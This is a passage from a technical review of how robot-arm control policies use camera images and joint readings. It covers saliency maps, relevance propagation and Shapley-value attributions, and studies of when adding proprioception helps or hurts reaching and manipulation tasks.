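The table gives success rates, averaged over five seeds, for the three groups of Jaco policies that had proprioception, domain randomisation or both.

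| Scene | Proprioception only | Randomisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard visuals | 0.995 | 0.650 | 0.991 |
| Yellow sphere | 0.451 | 0.640 | 0.987 |
| Red cube | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.970 |
| Dimmer light | 0.587 | 0.473 | 0.442 |
| Pixel noise | 0.478 | 0.575 | 0.896 |
| Reflective ground | 0.618 | 0.429 | 0.946 |
| Camera moved | 0.399 | 0.141 | 0.356 |
| Invisible robot | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.916 |

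Jaco policies with neither aid reached 0.995 of the targets with standard visuals and 0.274 with the red cube present.

The policies with both aids almost ignore the distractors, but dim light affects them more than it affects any other Jaco group. It affects the policies with neither aid least. Dai and colleagues see a trade-off between robustness to local changes and robustness to a global change in lighting. Their randomisation varied colours and textures but not lighting, so training never included a darker scene.

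When the camera was moved, the randomised Jaco policies without proprioception reached the fewest targets of the three groups in the table, even as a share of their success with standard visuals. This is odd because these policies have to find both the arm and the target in the image, and might be expected to tolerate a moved camera, since both shift together.

Distractors affected the Fetch policies less, and the yellow sphere had little effect. With the red cube, success fell from 0.983 to 0.913 for the randomised policies without proprioception and from 0.997 to 0.963 for those with it. Dimmer light lowered success in every Fetch group, somewhat more in those without proprioception. Reflections did little harm to the randomised policies compared with the others. Moving the camera lowered success in every group, though less in the randomised ones.

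### A policy that fails in the simpler scene

The study's most surprising result is that randomised Jaco policies without proprioception reach practically every target in randomised scenes but only 65.0% of them with the simulator's default visuals (first row of the table). Randomisation is meant to prepare a policy for the real world, but here it did not fully prepare the policies even for the default visuals, which are simpler than the training scenes.

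Dai and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the randomised visuals. To check whether the constant colour changes during an episode caused the gap, they trained further policies whose visuals changed only between episodes, but the gap remained. It disappeared when the policies had proprioception, which suggests that they had trouble finding the arm rather than the target. This may be because random colours make the parts of the arm easy to tell apart, whereas the default Jaco looks much the same all over, but they did not test this. The seeds also differ considerably, and the best one misses only about 20% of the targets.

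Because of this low starting point, comparing raw success rates between groups can mislead. With the red cube present, the randomised policies without proprioception have a success rate of 0.636, far below the 0.970 of those with proprioception. But their rate is only 0.014 lower than in the standard scene, a smaller drop than the 0.021 for the policies with proprioception.

### What the maps mark

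Dai and colleagues made occlusion maps for the standard scene, the scene with the yellow sphere and the scene with the red cube, replacing each occluded area with the same area of the average image. Most of the maps look alike and show the target prominently, whether or not the policy was trained with domain randomisation.

The clearest exceptions are the policies with neither randomisation nor proprioception. On both robots, their maps show high saliency on the distractors and on the robot itself, the latter as expected if these policies locate the robot visually. The Fetch policies with proprioception but no randomisation show saliency just above the gripper, although the joint readings already give the arm's position. This saliency disappears when randomisation is added. Fetch maps also show more saliency on the red cube than on the yellow sphere, which is consistent with the tests, where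 the cube harms performance more.

On the Jaco, the saliency around the target is so strong that any saliency on the arm is hard to see. This is true even of the randomised policies without proprioception, where the map must be misleading because these policies have to find the arm in the image. Dai and colleagues note that viewers can find the saliency on the arm when they already know to look for it, and call this a potential failure mode of saliency maps.

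The case is useful because the right answer is known in advance, which is rare in interpretability. Someone who saw only the map would probably conclude, wrongly, that the policy attends to the target and makes little use of the arm. The error probably has two causes. A heatmap's colours usually run from its lowest value to its highest, so one very strong region makes moderate values elsewhere look close to zero. The average baseline also understates the importance of an arm that looks much the same from frame to frame.

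### Making the robot invisible

The invisible-robot test addresses the same question by measuring behaviour. The share of targets reached fell to about zero in seven of the eight groups, but Jaco policies with both randomisation and proprioception still reached 91.6% of the targets. Dai and colleagues conclude that these policies locate the arm almost entirely from the joint readings and use the camera only to find the target.

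The failures are harder to interpret. Every training image contained an arm, so an image without one is unfamiliar to every policy, whatever the policy uses the arm for. Dai and colleagues give this caveat for the Fetch, which fills much of the picture. They can't rule out that the Fetch policies failed because the image was unfamiliar rather than because it no longer showed where the arm was.

The same caveat seems to apply to the Jaco policies with proprioception but no randomisation, which fell to 0.001. They may have learned to rely on the image of the arm, even though they had joint readings and could in principle have managed without it. But they are fragile in general, dropping to between 0.399 and 0.618 when the whole image changes, and removing the arm may be a more drastic change of the same kind. Success in this test is much more informative than failure, because a policy that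 still reaches the target when the arm is invisible can't need the image of the arm, whereas a policy that misses may have failed for either reason.

The saliency maps and the test seem to disagree for the randomised Fetch policies with proprioception. The maps lack the saliency near the gripper, which suggests that the policies use the joint readings to locate the arm. Yet they reach no targets when the arm disappears from the image. Either the maps fail to show that the policies use the image of the arm, as nearly happened with the Jaco, or the unfamiliar image disrupts the policies for some other reason. A less drastic test, such as drawing the arm in the wrong pose, would help to decide between these explanations. A policy should then miss in a predictable direction if it uses the image of the arm, and otherwise perform as before.

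### Saliency on a distractor and success in its presence

Saliency on a distractor did not reliably predict failures in the main tests. In several cases, a policy showed such saliency but did not lose more targets when the distractor was present.

The Fetch and Jaco policies with neither randomisation nor proprioception have similar saliency maps, with strong saliency on the robot and the distractors. However, the distractors badly affect the Jaco policies but not the Fetch policies. Dai and colleagues argue from this that saliency maps do not always reflect performance, though the Fetch's task is also easier, which might explain the difference.

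Comparisons within one robot avoid this problem. Among the randomised Fetch policies, the map for the policy with proprioception shows saliency on the red cube, yet this group lost only 0.034 when the cube was present, about half the 0.070 lost by the group without proprioception. The two non-randomised Jaco groups have very different maps, and only the group without proprioception shows much saliency on the robot. But their losses with the red cube are nearly the same, at 0.721 without proprioception and 0.737 with it.

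A saliency map and a success rate might not match for two reasons. A policy can respond to an object without making a mistake, for instance by detecting the cube in order to steer away from it. A policy can also respond strongly to the right object and still move wrongly. If the camera has moved by 20 cm, the target may dominate the map as before while the policy reaches for where the target would have been with the old camera position. Dai and colleagues found something like this in the Jaco's other test scenes, where the saliency stayed around the target (and around the arm, for policies without proprioception) but performance was poor.

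The comparison is also rough. A map describes one policy at one moment, while the success rates average over five policies and 80 or 250 targets. Dai and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not measure how much saliency fell on each object. With so few images, a map could look harmless because it came from an episode in which the policy happened to succeed. Their results refute the claim that saliency on a distractor always means failure, but they can't rule out a weaker statistical relationship.

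### When the distractor moves

A further test by Dai and colleagues complicates these comparisons. They took the best seed of each group and placed the distractor at nine positions, on the table for the Fetch and on the ground for the Jaco. The results table shows the average success rates next to those for the standard scene without a distractor, which are averaged over all five seeds.

| Robot | Randomisation | Proprioception | Standard scene | Yellow sphere, nine positions | Red cube, nine positions |
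|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 1.000 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fetch | no | yes | 1.000 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Fetch | yes | no | 0.983 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 0.997 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Jaco | no | no | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Jaco | no | yes | 0.995 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Jaco | yes | no | 0.650 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Jaco | yes | yes | 0.991 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

According to the accompanying text, the distractor's position has a relatively small effect. This is roughly true for the yellow sphere on the Jaco, where policies with proprioception alone score 0.45 here and 0.451 in the main test, and those with both aids score 0.91 and 0.987. It is hard to defend for the red cube. The randomised Fetch policies without proprioception drop from 0.913 in the main test to 0.50 here, and those with it drop from 0.963 to 0.49. The Jaco policies with both aids, which seemed almost unaffected by the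 cube in the main test, drop from 0.970 to 0.46. The policies here are also the best seeds, so one would expect them to score higher than the five-seed averages.

The authors may have meant that success varies little among the nine positions, since the table's margins range only from 0.02 to 0.11. That would not explain the large gap between these results and the main test. Perhaps the cube stood in an unusually harmless place in the main test. The text may also describe an earlier set of results, because it doesn't always match the numbers. For example, according to the text, the randomised Jaco policy without proprioception reached 15 of 250 targets when the robot was invisible, but the main table's average of 0.007 is only about nine hits for all five seeds together.

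The Fetch success rates may overstate how well the policies reach the target. A policy that always went to the cube would succeed whenever the target was within the 10 cm tolerance of the cube. This would happen for about 48% of possible targets with the cube in the middle of the target area, and about 12% with the cube in a corner. A policy with a success rate near 0.5 could therefore still be going to the cube quite often. Recording which object the end effector approached would have shown how often this happened.

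If the nine-position results are right, they weaken some of the evidence against saliency maps. The non-randomised Fetch policies without proprioception showed saliency on the distractors but seemed unharmed by them, which made their maps look like false alarms. With the cube in other positions, the best of these policies reaches only 0.44 of the targets, so the maps could have been valid warnings. The saliency on the cube in the randomised Fetch policy with proprioception could have been one too. However, the randomised Fetch policy without proprioception does about as badly (0.50 against 0.49), so the maps still don't separate the policies by how much the cube harms them. The two non-randomised Jaco policies also still perform nearly equally, despite their different maps.

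Later work supports the suspicion that testing a policy on one arrangement of objects is not enough. *Distracted Robot* (2025) tested vision-language-action models in cluttered scenes and found that distractors made every model succeed less often. Each of three models it compared also succeeded in many scenes where the other two failed. A policy's result in one scene is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another, or how it compares with a different policy.

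### Heatmaps and failures in recent robot policies

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Dai and colleagues' comparison on reaching policies trained by reinforcement learning. Recent evidence comes mainly from policies trained to imitate recorded demonstrations and from tasks such as picking up and placing objects.

Several studies use heatmaps to explain failures after they happen. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) studied Octo, a large robot policy trained on real-world data, which performed much worse in simulation even though the task and images had changed very little. They examined what Octo focused on with a modified version of Grad-CAM and concluded that it generalises poorly to new visuals and does not reliably connect instructions to images. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) presents heatmaps of failures by OpenVLA,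 a vision-language-action model, on nine tasks. When the instruction was to move a blue plastic bottle near a sponge, the heatmap highlighted a Coke can, an object common in the model's training data.

The Coke can is a plausible explanation of that failure, but maps from failed runs alone can't show that the pattern predicts failure. The can might be just as salient in successful runs. The maps also average over the seven numbers that make up an action, including the gripper command, so they don't show whether the can affected the direction of movement.

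Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, put saliency to a more practical test by using it during training. Their method blends each training image $x$ with an unrelated image $x_0$, but spares the pixels that the policy's own saliency map $s$ marks as important:

$$x^* = s \odot x + (1 - s) \odot x_0$$

If the maps contained no useful information, saliency-guided blending should work no better than blending every pixel equally. The measure was the gap between a baseline policy's success in familiar scenes and the trained policy's success in scenes with new backgrounds or distractors. In simulation, the gap was 0.60 with ordinary random cropping, 0.24 with equal blending and 0.14 with saliency-guided blending. On a physical robot, the gaps were 0.71, 0.18 and 0.05. The maps therefore contain information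 about what matters for the task, at least on average over many training images.

These results compare training methods, so they do not show whether a person can judge a policy by looking at its map. A policy with a tidy heatmap centred on the target may be no more robust than one with a messier map.

*Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) comes closer to that question by comparing ways of summarising image features before they reach the part of the network that chooses actions. Saliency was concentrated on the object and the gripper when the summaries kept each feature's location, and was often more diffuse when they kept only its strength. The authors describe the maps as consistent with their quantitative results. However, the comparison is between network designs, and a design can improve both the maps and the success rate without the maps predicting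 when a particular policy will fail.

*What Matters, When?* (2026) makes more cautious claims about its heatmaps, using attention maps only for diagnosis and describing its analysis of the network's internal activity as correlational. It studied ACT, an imitation-learning policy that predicts several actions at a time, on two tasks that involve picking up an object and placing it in a receptacle. Success fell from 98.5% and 99.7% in clean scenes to 39.5% and 14.0% with a mixture of distractors. The study tested its explanation, that the policy was choosing the wrong object or destination, by modifying the policy to receive a prompt for the relevant object at each stage. In one set of trials with mixed distractors, the standard policy failed every time, while the modified one succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts on one task and 12 of 20 on the other. This supports the explanation more strongly than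 any heatmap could, because the modification targeted the suspected cause and raised the success rate.

Predicting failures would require maps or other measurements from many successful and failed episodes, taken before the outcome is clear. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, take roughly this approach, but use the network's internal activity instead of heatmaps. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the activity into features researchers can study individually, and learn how those features behave in successful and failed runs. In simulation and on a physical robot, changes in the features helped detect failures while the robot was still moving.

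## How much do the camera and each joint reading contribute to a movement?

A heatmap compares pixels only with other pixels, so it can't show whether a movement depends more on the camera or on the joint readings. Dai and colleagues approached this question indirectly, by making the robot invisible and counting the missed targets. Input attribution is more direct because it scores every pixel and joint angle on one scale, which lets a researcher compare the image's total score with the scores for the joints.

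Joint readings differ from pixels in ways that can distort a comparison of their contributions. They can be negative, which causes problems for relevance propagation, a family of methods developed for image classifiers. They also duplicate one another, because the joint angles together determine the end effector's position. This duplication causes problems for Shapley values, the other approach researchers have tried on robot arms.

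### Passing relevance back through the network

Relevance propagation starts with an output, such as the torque (turning force) for one joint, and treats its value as the total relevance. It divides this relevance among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units beneath it, until all the relevance has reached the inputs. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that the procedure also yields a relevance for every hidden unit without extra computation.

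Different methods share out the relevance by different rules. A common one is the $z^+$ rule. If unit $i$ has activity $x_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, it receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j, \qquad w_{ij}^+ = \max(w_{ij}, 0)$$

Suppose unit $j$ has a relevance of 10, and three units below it contribute 3, 2 and −1 to its activity. The rule leaves out the negative contribution and divides the 10 in the ratio 3 to 2, so the units receive 6, 4 and 0.

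Deep Taylor Decomposition justifies this rule by approximating each layer with a linear function around a point where the layer's output is zero. This point is certain to exist only if the inputs and the output are positive. Image classifiers can meet this condition, but joint angles, joint velocities and torques are centred on zero, so they can be negative.

### Two changes for robot arms

In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2023) adapt relevance propagation to policies that output joint torques. Their first change is to weight the torques when combining them, because a torque at the shoulder swings the whole arm, whereas the same torque at the wrist may hardly move the end effector. They give each joint $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$ proportional to $\Delta p_j / \tau_j$, where $\Delta p_j$ is how far the end effector moves when only that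 joint's torque $\tau_j$ acts. Computing these weights requires a model of the arm's physics. Without one, they set every weight to 1.

The second change handles negative numbers. If a torque is negative, the method flips its sign and the signs of the weights leading to it, which preserves the size of each contribution. It also flips the sign of a negative input and the signs of the weights leading from it. For example, a joint angle of −0.5 with a weight of −2 contributes +1 to the unit above. The original rule would give that angle no relevance because the weight is negative, but the modified rule counts the full contribution.

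A simple case shows the effect of both changes. Suppose a hidden unit contributes +2 to a positive torque at one joint and −2 to a negative torque at another. The plain sum is 0, as if the unit had no influence on the arm. The sum of the absolute values is 4. If the joints have weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the unit's relevance is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 2 = 1.8$. (The full rule also normalises the contributions at each joint.)

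Taking absolute values prevents the false zero but discards direction. Because the weights measure only how far the end effector moves, a unit still receives high relevance when its effects on two joints largely cancel out at the end effector. The result therefore shows how strongly an input drives the joints, but not whether it drives the arm towards the target.

### The balance in two reaching policies

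Kim and Choi analysed one simulated and one real reaching task. In the simulation, an arm with two joints had to reach one of four targets. The policy received a camera image and the positions and velocities of both joints and the end effector. In the real task, a two-armed Baxter robot had to bring a block in its right gripper to the end of its left arm. Its policy received the image and the right arm's joint positions and velocities, but no readings from the left arm, so only the image showed where the target was.

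They trained the policies by guided policy search. An optimiser first computes a trajectory for each training condition from the arm's joint configuration, without the camera. The network then learns to reproduce these trajectories from the camera image and joint readings. This is closer to imitation than to the trial and error Dai and colleagues used.

In the simulated task, the image received about 20% of the relevance, averaged over a reach, and the robot's readings received about 80%. On the Baxter, the image received about 35% and the readings about 65%. Position was the most relevant kind of reading in both tasks and velocity the least. In the simulation, the image, the joint positions and the end effector's position together accounted for more than 90% of the relevance. In a third task, inserting a peg into a hole, the image received the larger share, about 60%.

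An input can have only a fifth of the relevance, as the camera image did in simulation, and still be indispensable. The simulated policy's readings gave the end effector's position, so it needed the image only to tell four targets apart. Without the camera, its choice of target would be a guess, presumably wrong about three times in four.

During the reach, the relevance of the image also fell considerably from a high level at the first step, while that of position started low and rose steeply. The relevance of velocity fell. Kim and Choi attribute these changes to the training method. At the start, the arm is in a similar position whatever the target, so only the image indicates which trajectory to follow. Once the trajectories have separated, the joint positions indicate which one the arm is on, and the policy can continue along it without relying much on the camera.

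If this is right, the result may depend heavily on having only four targets. The policy learns just four trajectories, so the arm's position halfway through the movement is almost enough to identify the target. If targets were spread over a whole table, many trajectories would pass close to each other, and a policy would probably need the image for longer.

To see how the policy responds to a surprise, the researchers moved the target during the reach to a random place between the training targets. Position relevance dropped immediately and recovered after several steps. Image and velocity relevance rose immediately, and velocity relevance then fell again. The policy evidently still responded to the image late in the movement, so it wasn't just replaying a trajectory. The researchers report these changes in relevance but not how often the arm reached the new target.

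They conclude that position readings are responsible for fine movement near the target and velocity readings for large movements far from it. The way the method calculates relevance suggests a simpler explanation for the velocity result. An input's relevance is proportional to its value, so a velocity reading loses relevance whenever the arm slows down, even if the network weights it the same as before. An arm slows down as it approaches a target and speeds up again when the target jumps away, which would produce the same pattern.

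### Relevance in the wrong places

Kim and Choi also mapped relevance onto the camera image. Their network reduces the image to feature points, a short list of image positions, before combining it with the readings. In simulated reaching, most of these points lay on the target, but one at the top of the image and one at the bottom right lay elsewhere and had high relevance. The Baxter policy used the block and the robot's arm, but points at the top right and bottom of the image affected it more, even though they seem irrelevant to the task. In a door-opening task, the irrelevant points outnumbered the others and had higher relevance. All the policies still succeeded.

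They infer that a policy can succeed without referring to the relevant parts of the image. The reaching results don't support a claim this strong, because the same policies also used points on the target, the block or the arm. The results show only that a policy can succeed when the background has high relevance, much as some of the policies of Dai and colleagues succeeded with saliency on a distractor.

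The background points may be harmless. A point on a fixed object has almost constant coordinates, so it adds almost the same amount to a torque at every step. Relevance propagation assigns relevance to the point for this amount, even though a constant can't make the arm go to one target rather than another. If somebody moved the object, the torque would change, which could be dangerous. The study didn't test which of these inputs affect the reach by covering or moving the background objects.

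### How much the agreement of three methods proves

Since nobody knows the true relevance of an input, Kim and Choi compared three methods. They used Deep Taylor Decomposition with the changes described above, Relative Attributing Propagation, and Guided Backpropagation. Relative Attributing Propagation keeps negative contributions by using their absolute size. Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but discards its negative parts at every layer. Kim and Choi multiplied its result by the input values to make it comparable with the others.

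The three methods assigned similar shares of the contribution to each input, and those shares changed similarly over time. The published charts for reaching show only Deep Taylor Decomposition. The charts comparing all three are for door opening, though the text reports that all three methods ranked joint position first on the Baxter too.

Agreement between the methods is good evidence only if their results would have differed had the answer been wrong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, give reasons to doubt this for two of the three. They tested eight methods of this general type on image classifiers, and for all except DeepLIFT, the heatmap hardly depended on the network's later layers. For instance, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed the same after they replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, even though this layer determines the prediction.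 Deep Taylor Decomposition also failed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf did not test Relative Attributing Propagation.

With the $z^+$ rule, this happens because every layer redistributes relevance using only positive shares, which gradually averages away any differences. In a network with two units, A and B, in each layer, unit A might pass 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to the B below it, while unit B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. The table shows how much relevance the lower unit A holds, depending on where it started.

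| Layers passed | All relevance started at A | All relevance started at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

After three layers, the result is nearly the same for both starting points, which in a robot policy would be torques. If the maps for different torques converge like this, weighting the joints makes little difference, and the map mostly reflects the early layers. The problem may be milder for policy networks, which are usually much shallower than large image classifiers. But Sixt and colleagues show that two methods can share a flaw, and the three methods here all multiply by the input value, which complicates the velocity result.

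### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values start from conditions that a fair division of credit must satisfy, whereas relevance propagation starts from a rule for dividing credit and leaves its users to judge whether the results look right. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Winning a vote takes a majority of the 100 seats, so any two parties can win together but no party can win alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always provides the majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference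 in seats.

For a policy, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the output. Let $v(C)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $C$ are known, and let $n$ be the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all inputs. The term in square brackets is what input $i$ adds to a particular set, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that set comes before it.

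Shapley values are the only division of credit among inputs that meets four conditions. The values add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known. An input that never changes the output gets zero, and two inputs that always add the same amount get equal values. If the output is a weighted sum of two functions, each input's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those functions.

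The formula takes one evaluation of $v$ for each set of inputs. Eight inputs have 256 sets, 20 have about a million, and the 30 joint readings of a Fetch policy have about a billion. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a collection of methods that approximate the result, and it was one of the two most used tools for scoring inputs in the studies that Hickling and colleagues reviewed. KernelSHAP works for any model, whereas Deep SHAP works only for neural networks and uses the rules of DeepLIFT, the one method that passed the test of Sixt and colleagues. *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2024) applied Deep SHAP to a network that predicts an arm's next state, because KernelSHAP was significantly slower.

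### Explaining a policy that moves a lever

In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) used Deep SHAP on a small physical arm that moves a lever to a given angle. The end effector starts between 17 and 27 cm from the lever, so the arm has to reach the lever before it can push it or grasp and pull it. The policy receives no camera images. Its 20 inputs include the joint angles and velocities, the position of the lever's base, the distance from the end effector to that base, and the lever's current and desired angles. Its four outputs are changes in the angles of three joints and a command to open or close the gripper.

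They trained the policy in two simulators with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm suited to continuous actions, and transferred it to the real arm without further training. They combined DDPG with hindsight experience replay, which turns a failed attempt into a useful example by treating the angle the lever reached as the desired one. They then recorded five episodes on the real arm, explained the first and used the other four as background data, which supply typical values to stand in for unknown inputs.

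The lever's current and desired angles had the largest SHAP values. This makes sense, because the policy needs both to move the lever in the right direction. The horizontal and vertical distances from the end effector to the lever's base also mattered, as expected. The joint angles contributed surprisingly little, even though three of the four outputs are changes to joint angles.

Remman and Lekkas suspect the method may be at fault because it assumes the inputs are independent of one another. They also found it hard to tell from the plots whether to trust the policy more or less. In the second episode, the arm pushed the lever too far and then grasped its base by mistake. Explaining that error would have been a more demanding test than explaining the first episode.

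The background data also limit what the SHAP values can measure. The lever was fixed to a board, so the position of its base was identical in every real episode. The SHAP value of this position must therefore be zero however much the policy relies on it, as with a pixel that equals its baseline value. Relevance propagation, by contrast, may assign high relevance to a constant input.

### When one reading duplicates another

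In the lever task, the distances to the lever's base depend on the joint angles, because the base doesn't move. Beechey and colleagues discuss two ways to calculate an output when some inputs are unknown. The marginal approach ignores such dependence and fills in each unknown input with values from other situations. The conditional approach uses only values that can occur together with the known inputs.

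Suppose a policy has two inputs and the output $f = x_1$, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Both inputs average 0 and are currently 1. Under both the marginal and conditional approaches, the expected output is 0 when neither input is known and 1 when $x_1$ is known. The approaches differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal approach replaces $x_1$ with its average, so the output is 0, and the Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The conditional approach uses the fact that $x_1$ must be 1 when $x_2 = 1$, so the output is 1. Either input alone is then enough to determine the output, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

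Both answers are correct. The marginal values show which input the network uses in its calculation, and the conditional values show which inputs carry the information. The marginal values are the useful ones here for an engineer worried about a faulty sensor, because a fault in $x_2$ alone would not change the output. The conditional values would wrongly suggest that both sensors were equally critical.

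The marginal approach can produce impossible inputs, such as the joint angles of an outstretched arm combined with the lever distance of a folded one. The network was never trained on such combinations, so its output for them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach for this reason.

The low values for the joint angles in the lever task could therefore have two causes. The policy may take the arm's position from the distances and make little use of the angles, in which case the values are correct but counterintuitive. Or the impossible combinations may have distorted the values. The single explained episode isn't enough to tell which is right.

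### Causal SHAP

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) tried another way to handle dependent inputs. Causal SHAP calculates what would happen to the unknown inputs if someone set the known ones to their current values, so it includes indirect effects, where one input influences the output by changing another. For example, changing a joint angle moves the end effector and so changes the distance to the lever, but altering only the reported distance would not move the joints.

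The difference is easiest to see in the previous example if $x_1$ is a joint angle and $x_2$ is a distance determined by that angle. The table gives the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$, in that order, for two networks that behave identically as long as the inputs agree.

| Network | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the joint angle, $f = x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Uses only the distance, $f = x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

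Causal SHAP gives the joint angle half of the credit in the second network, even though that network never uses the angle directly. This correctly describes the whole robot, because moving the joint changes the output, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what the network uses.

To make the explanations easier to interpret, they trained a new lever policy with eight inputs instead of 20. The eight were three joint angles, the gripper opening, two distances and the two lever angles. They compared causal SHAP with KernelSHAP, which uses the marginal approach, at three moments on the real arm: pushing the lever, just grasping it, and pulling it.

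KernelSHAP generally assigned more importance to the distances, while causal SHAP assigned more to the joint angles. The difference was clearest during the pull, when the distances accounted for over half of the total under KernelSHAP for three of the four outputs. Both methods assigned little importance to the gripper opening for moving the joints during the push. When the arm grasped the lever, causal SHAP ranked the lever's current angle lowest overall, which is odd because the gripper has to close around the lever at that point.

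Remman and colleagues conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with intuition, mainly because it gives more weight to the joint angles. However, the method needs a causal ordering of the inputs, which they wrote by hand, with the joint angles near the top and the lever's current angle at the bottom. Causal SHAP passes credit upwards along this ordering, so the extra weight on the joint angles comes partly from the ordering. They suggest that the ordering also explains the lever angle's low rank. The software also required them to include a link from the joints to the gripper, which they doubted. Their comparison shows how much the choice of method affects the results, but it doesn't show which method describes the network better.

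### Continuous movements

Both lever studies applied SHAP to each output separately. Beechey and colleagues provide a formal basis for this. With continuous actions the probability of any exact movement is zero, so they explain the average movement $\mu(s)$ that the policy would choose in situation $s$. When only the inputs in $C$ are known, their method averages this movement over the situations that match those inputs:

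$$\tilde{\mu}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Situations count in proportion to how often the policy encounters them. If a joint's velocity command is 0.4 radians per second now and 0.1 on average, the Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the difference, 0.3. This calculation keeps the sign of each input's contribution to each joint, whereas the score that Zhao and colleagues used for their heatmaps loses it by reducing the whole movement to a single length. They developed the theory but gave no worked example, because estimating the averages for continuous inputs is a hard problem.

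They also separate behaviour from outcomes. In their example, a self-driving car follows a road sign to the right, but the road to the left is equally short. The sign affects the car's behaviour but not the length of the trip. Similarly, a joint reading could determine whether an arm reaches with its elbow high or low without affecting whether it arrives. Most attributions for robot arms, including all those above, concern behaviour, so they can't show which inputs a successful reach requires.

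Calculating Shapley values still takes a lot of computation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate outputs when inputs are missing and another to predict the Shapley values directly. They describe the method for the probabilities of discrete actions, which the Fetch and Jaco policies also output. Comparing only the camera with the joints as a whole would take less computation, because the image can be treated as one player and all the joint readings as another, leaving four sets to evaluate. The researcher still has to choose what input the policy receives when the image is "unknown".

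### When joint readings crowd out the camera

An attribution can show that a policy relies on its joint readings, but not whether this reliance helps the policy. Recent work has examined whether it does by comparing policies with and without proprioception, mostly ones trained by imitation. The results conflict, and *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) describes the literature as unclear about the benefits of adding proprioception to vision.

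*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that removing proprioceptive readings raised the average success rate on real robots from 0% to 85% in tests at new heights, and from 6% to 64% in tests with horizontal shifts. According to the study, policies with the readings had overfitted to the training trajectories. The improvement came under two conditions: the policies output relative movements of the end effector, which require less knowledge of how the arm is bent than joint commands do, and two wide-angle wrist cameras kept everything relevant in view.

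Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, identified when adding proprioception lowers success. They had a camera-only policy carry out an assembly task, but for ten steps replaced its actions with those of a policy that also used proprioception. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily forward. Success fell noticeably when the arm was locating the base or fitting the parts together, which are moments when it has to change its motion and find something in the image. Because this test measures success, it doesn't depend on whether a relevance score is correct.

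They attribute the problem to training. Joint readings are compact, and a network can quickly learn to predict much of a demonstrated movement from them, so it has less to gain from learning to use the image. To test this, they weakened the training updates to the proprioceptive part of the network around changes of motion. The table compares the three kinds of policy in simulation. The first column gives the average over eight tasks, and the others cover only the assembly task.

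| Policy | Eight tasks | Assembly | Objects in new positions | After further online training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 72.6% | 82.6% | 78% | 88% |
| Camera and proprioception | 62.8% | 74.6% | 62% | 78% |
| Both, with weakened updates | 80.7% | 94.2% | 88% | 94% |

The last row shows that proprioception itself isn't harmful. Policies that had both inputs and learned to use the image did better than policies with the camera alone. The standard policies with both inputs fell furthest behind the camera-only policies when objects were in new positions. They did about as well as them with recoloured objects or coloured lighting, probably because such changes don't affect joint readings.

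These results seem to contradict those of Dai and colleagues, whose randomised Jaco policies reached far more targets with proprioception than without it. The Jaco policies output joint velocities, so the joint readings were more useful to them. They were also trained with a reward for reaching the target, and a smooth movement to the wrong place earns little of that reward. A policy trained by imitation, however, can match much of a demonstration by continuing the arm's current movement.

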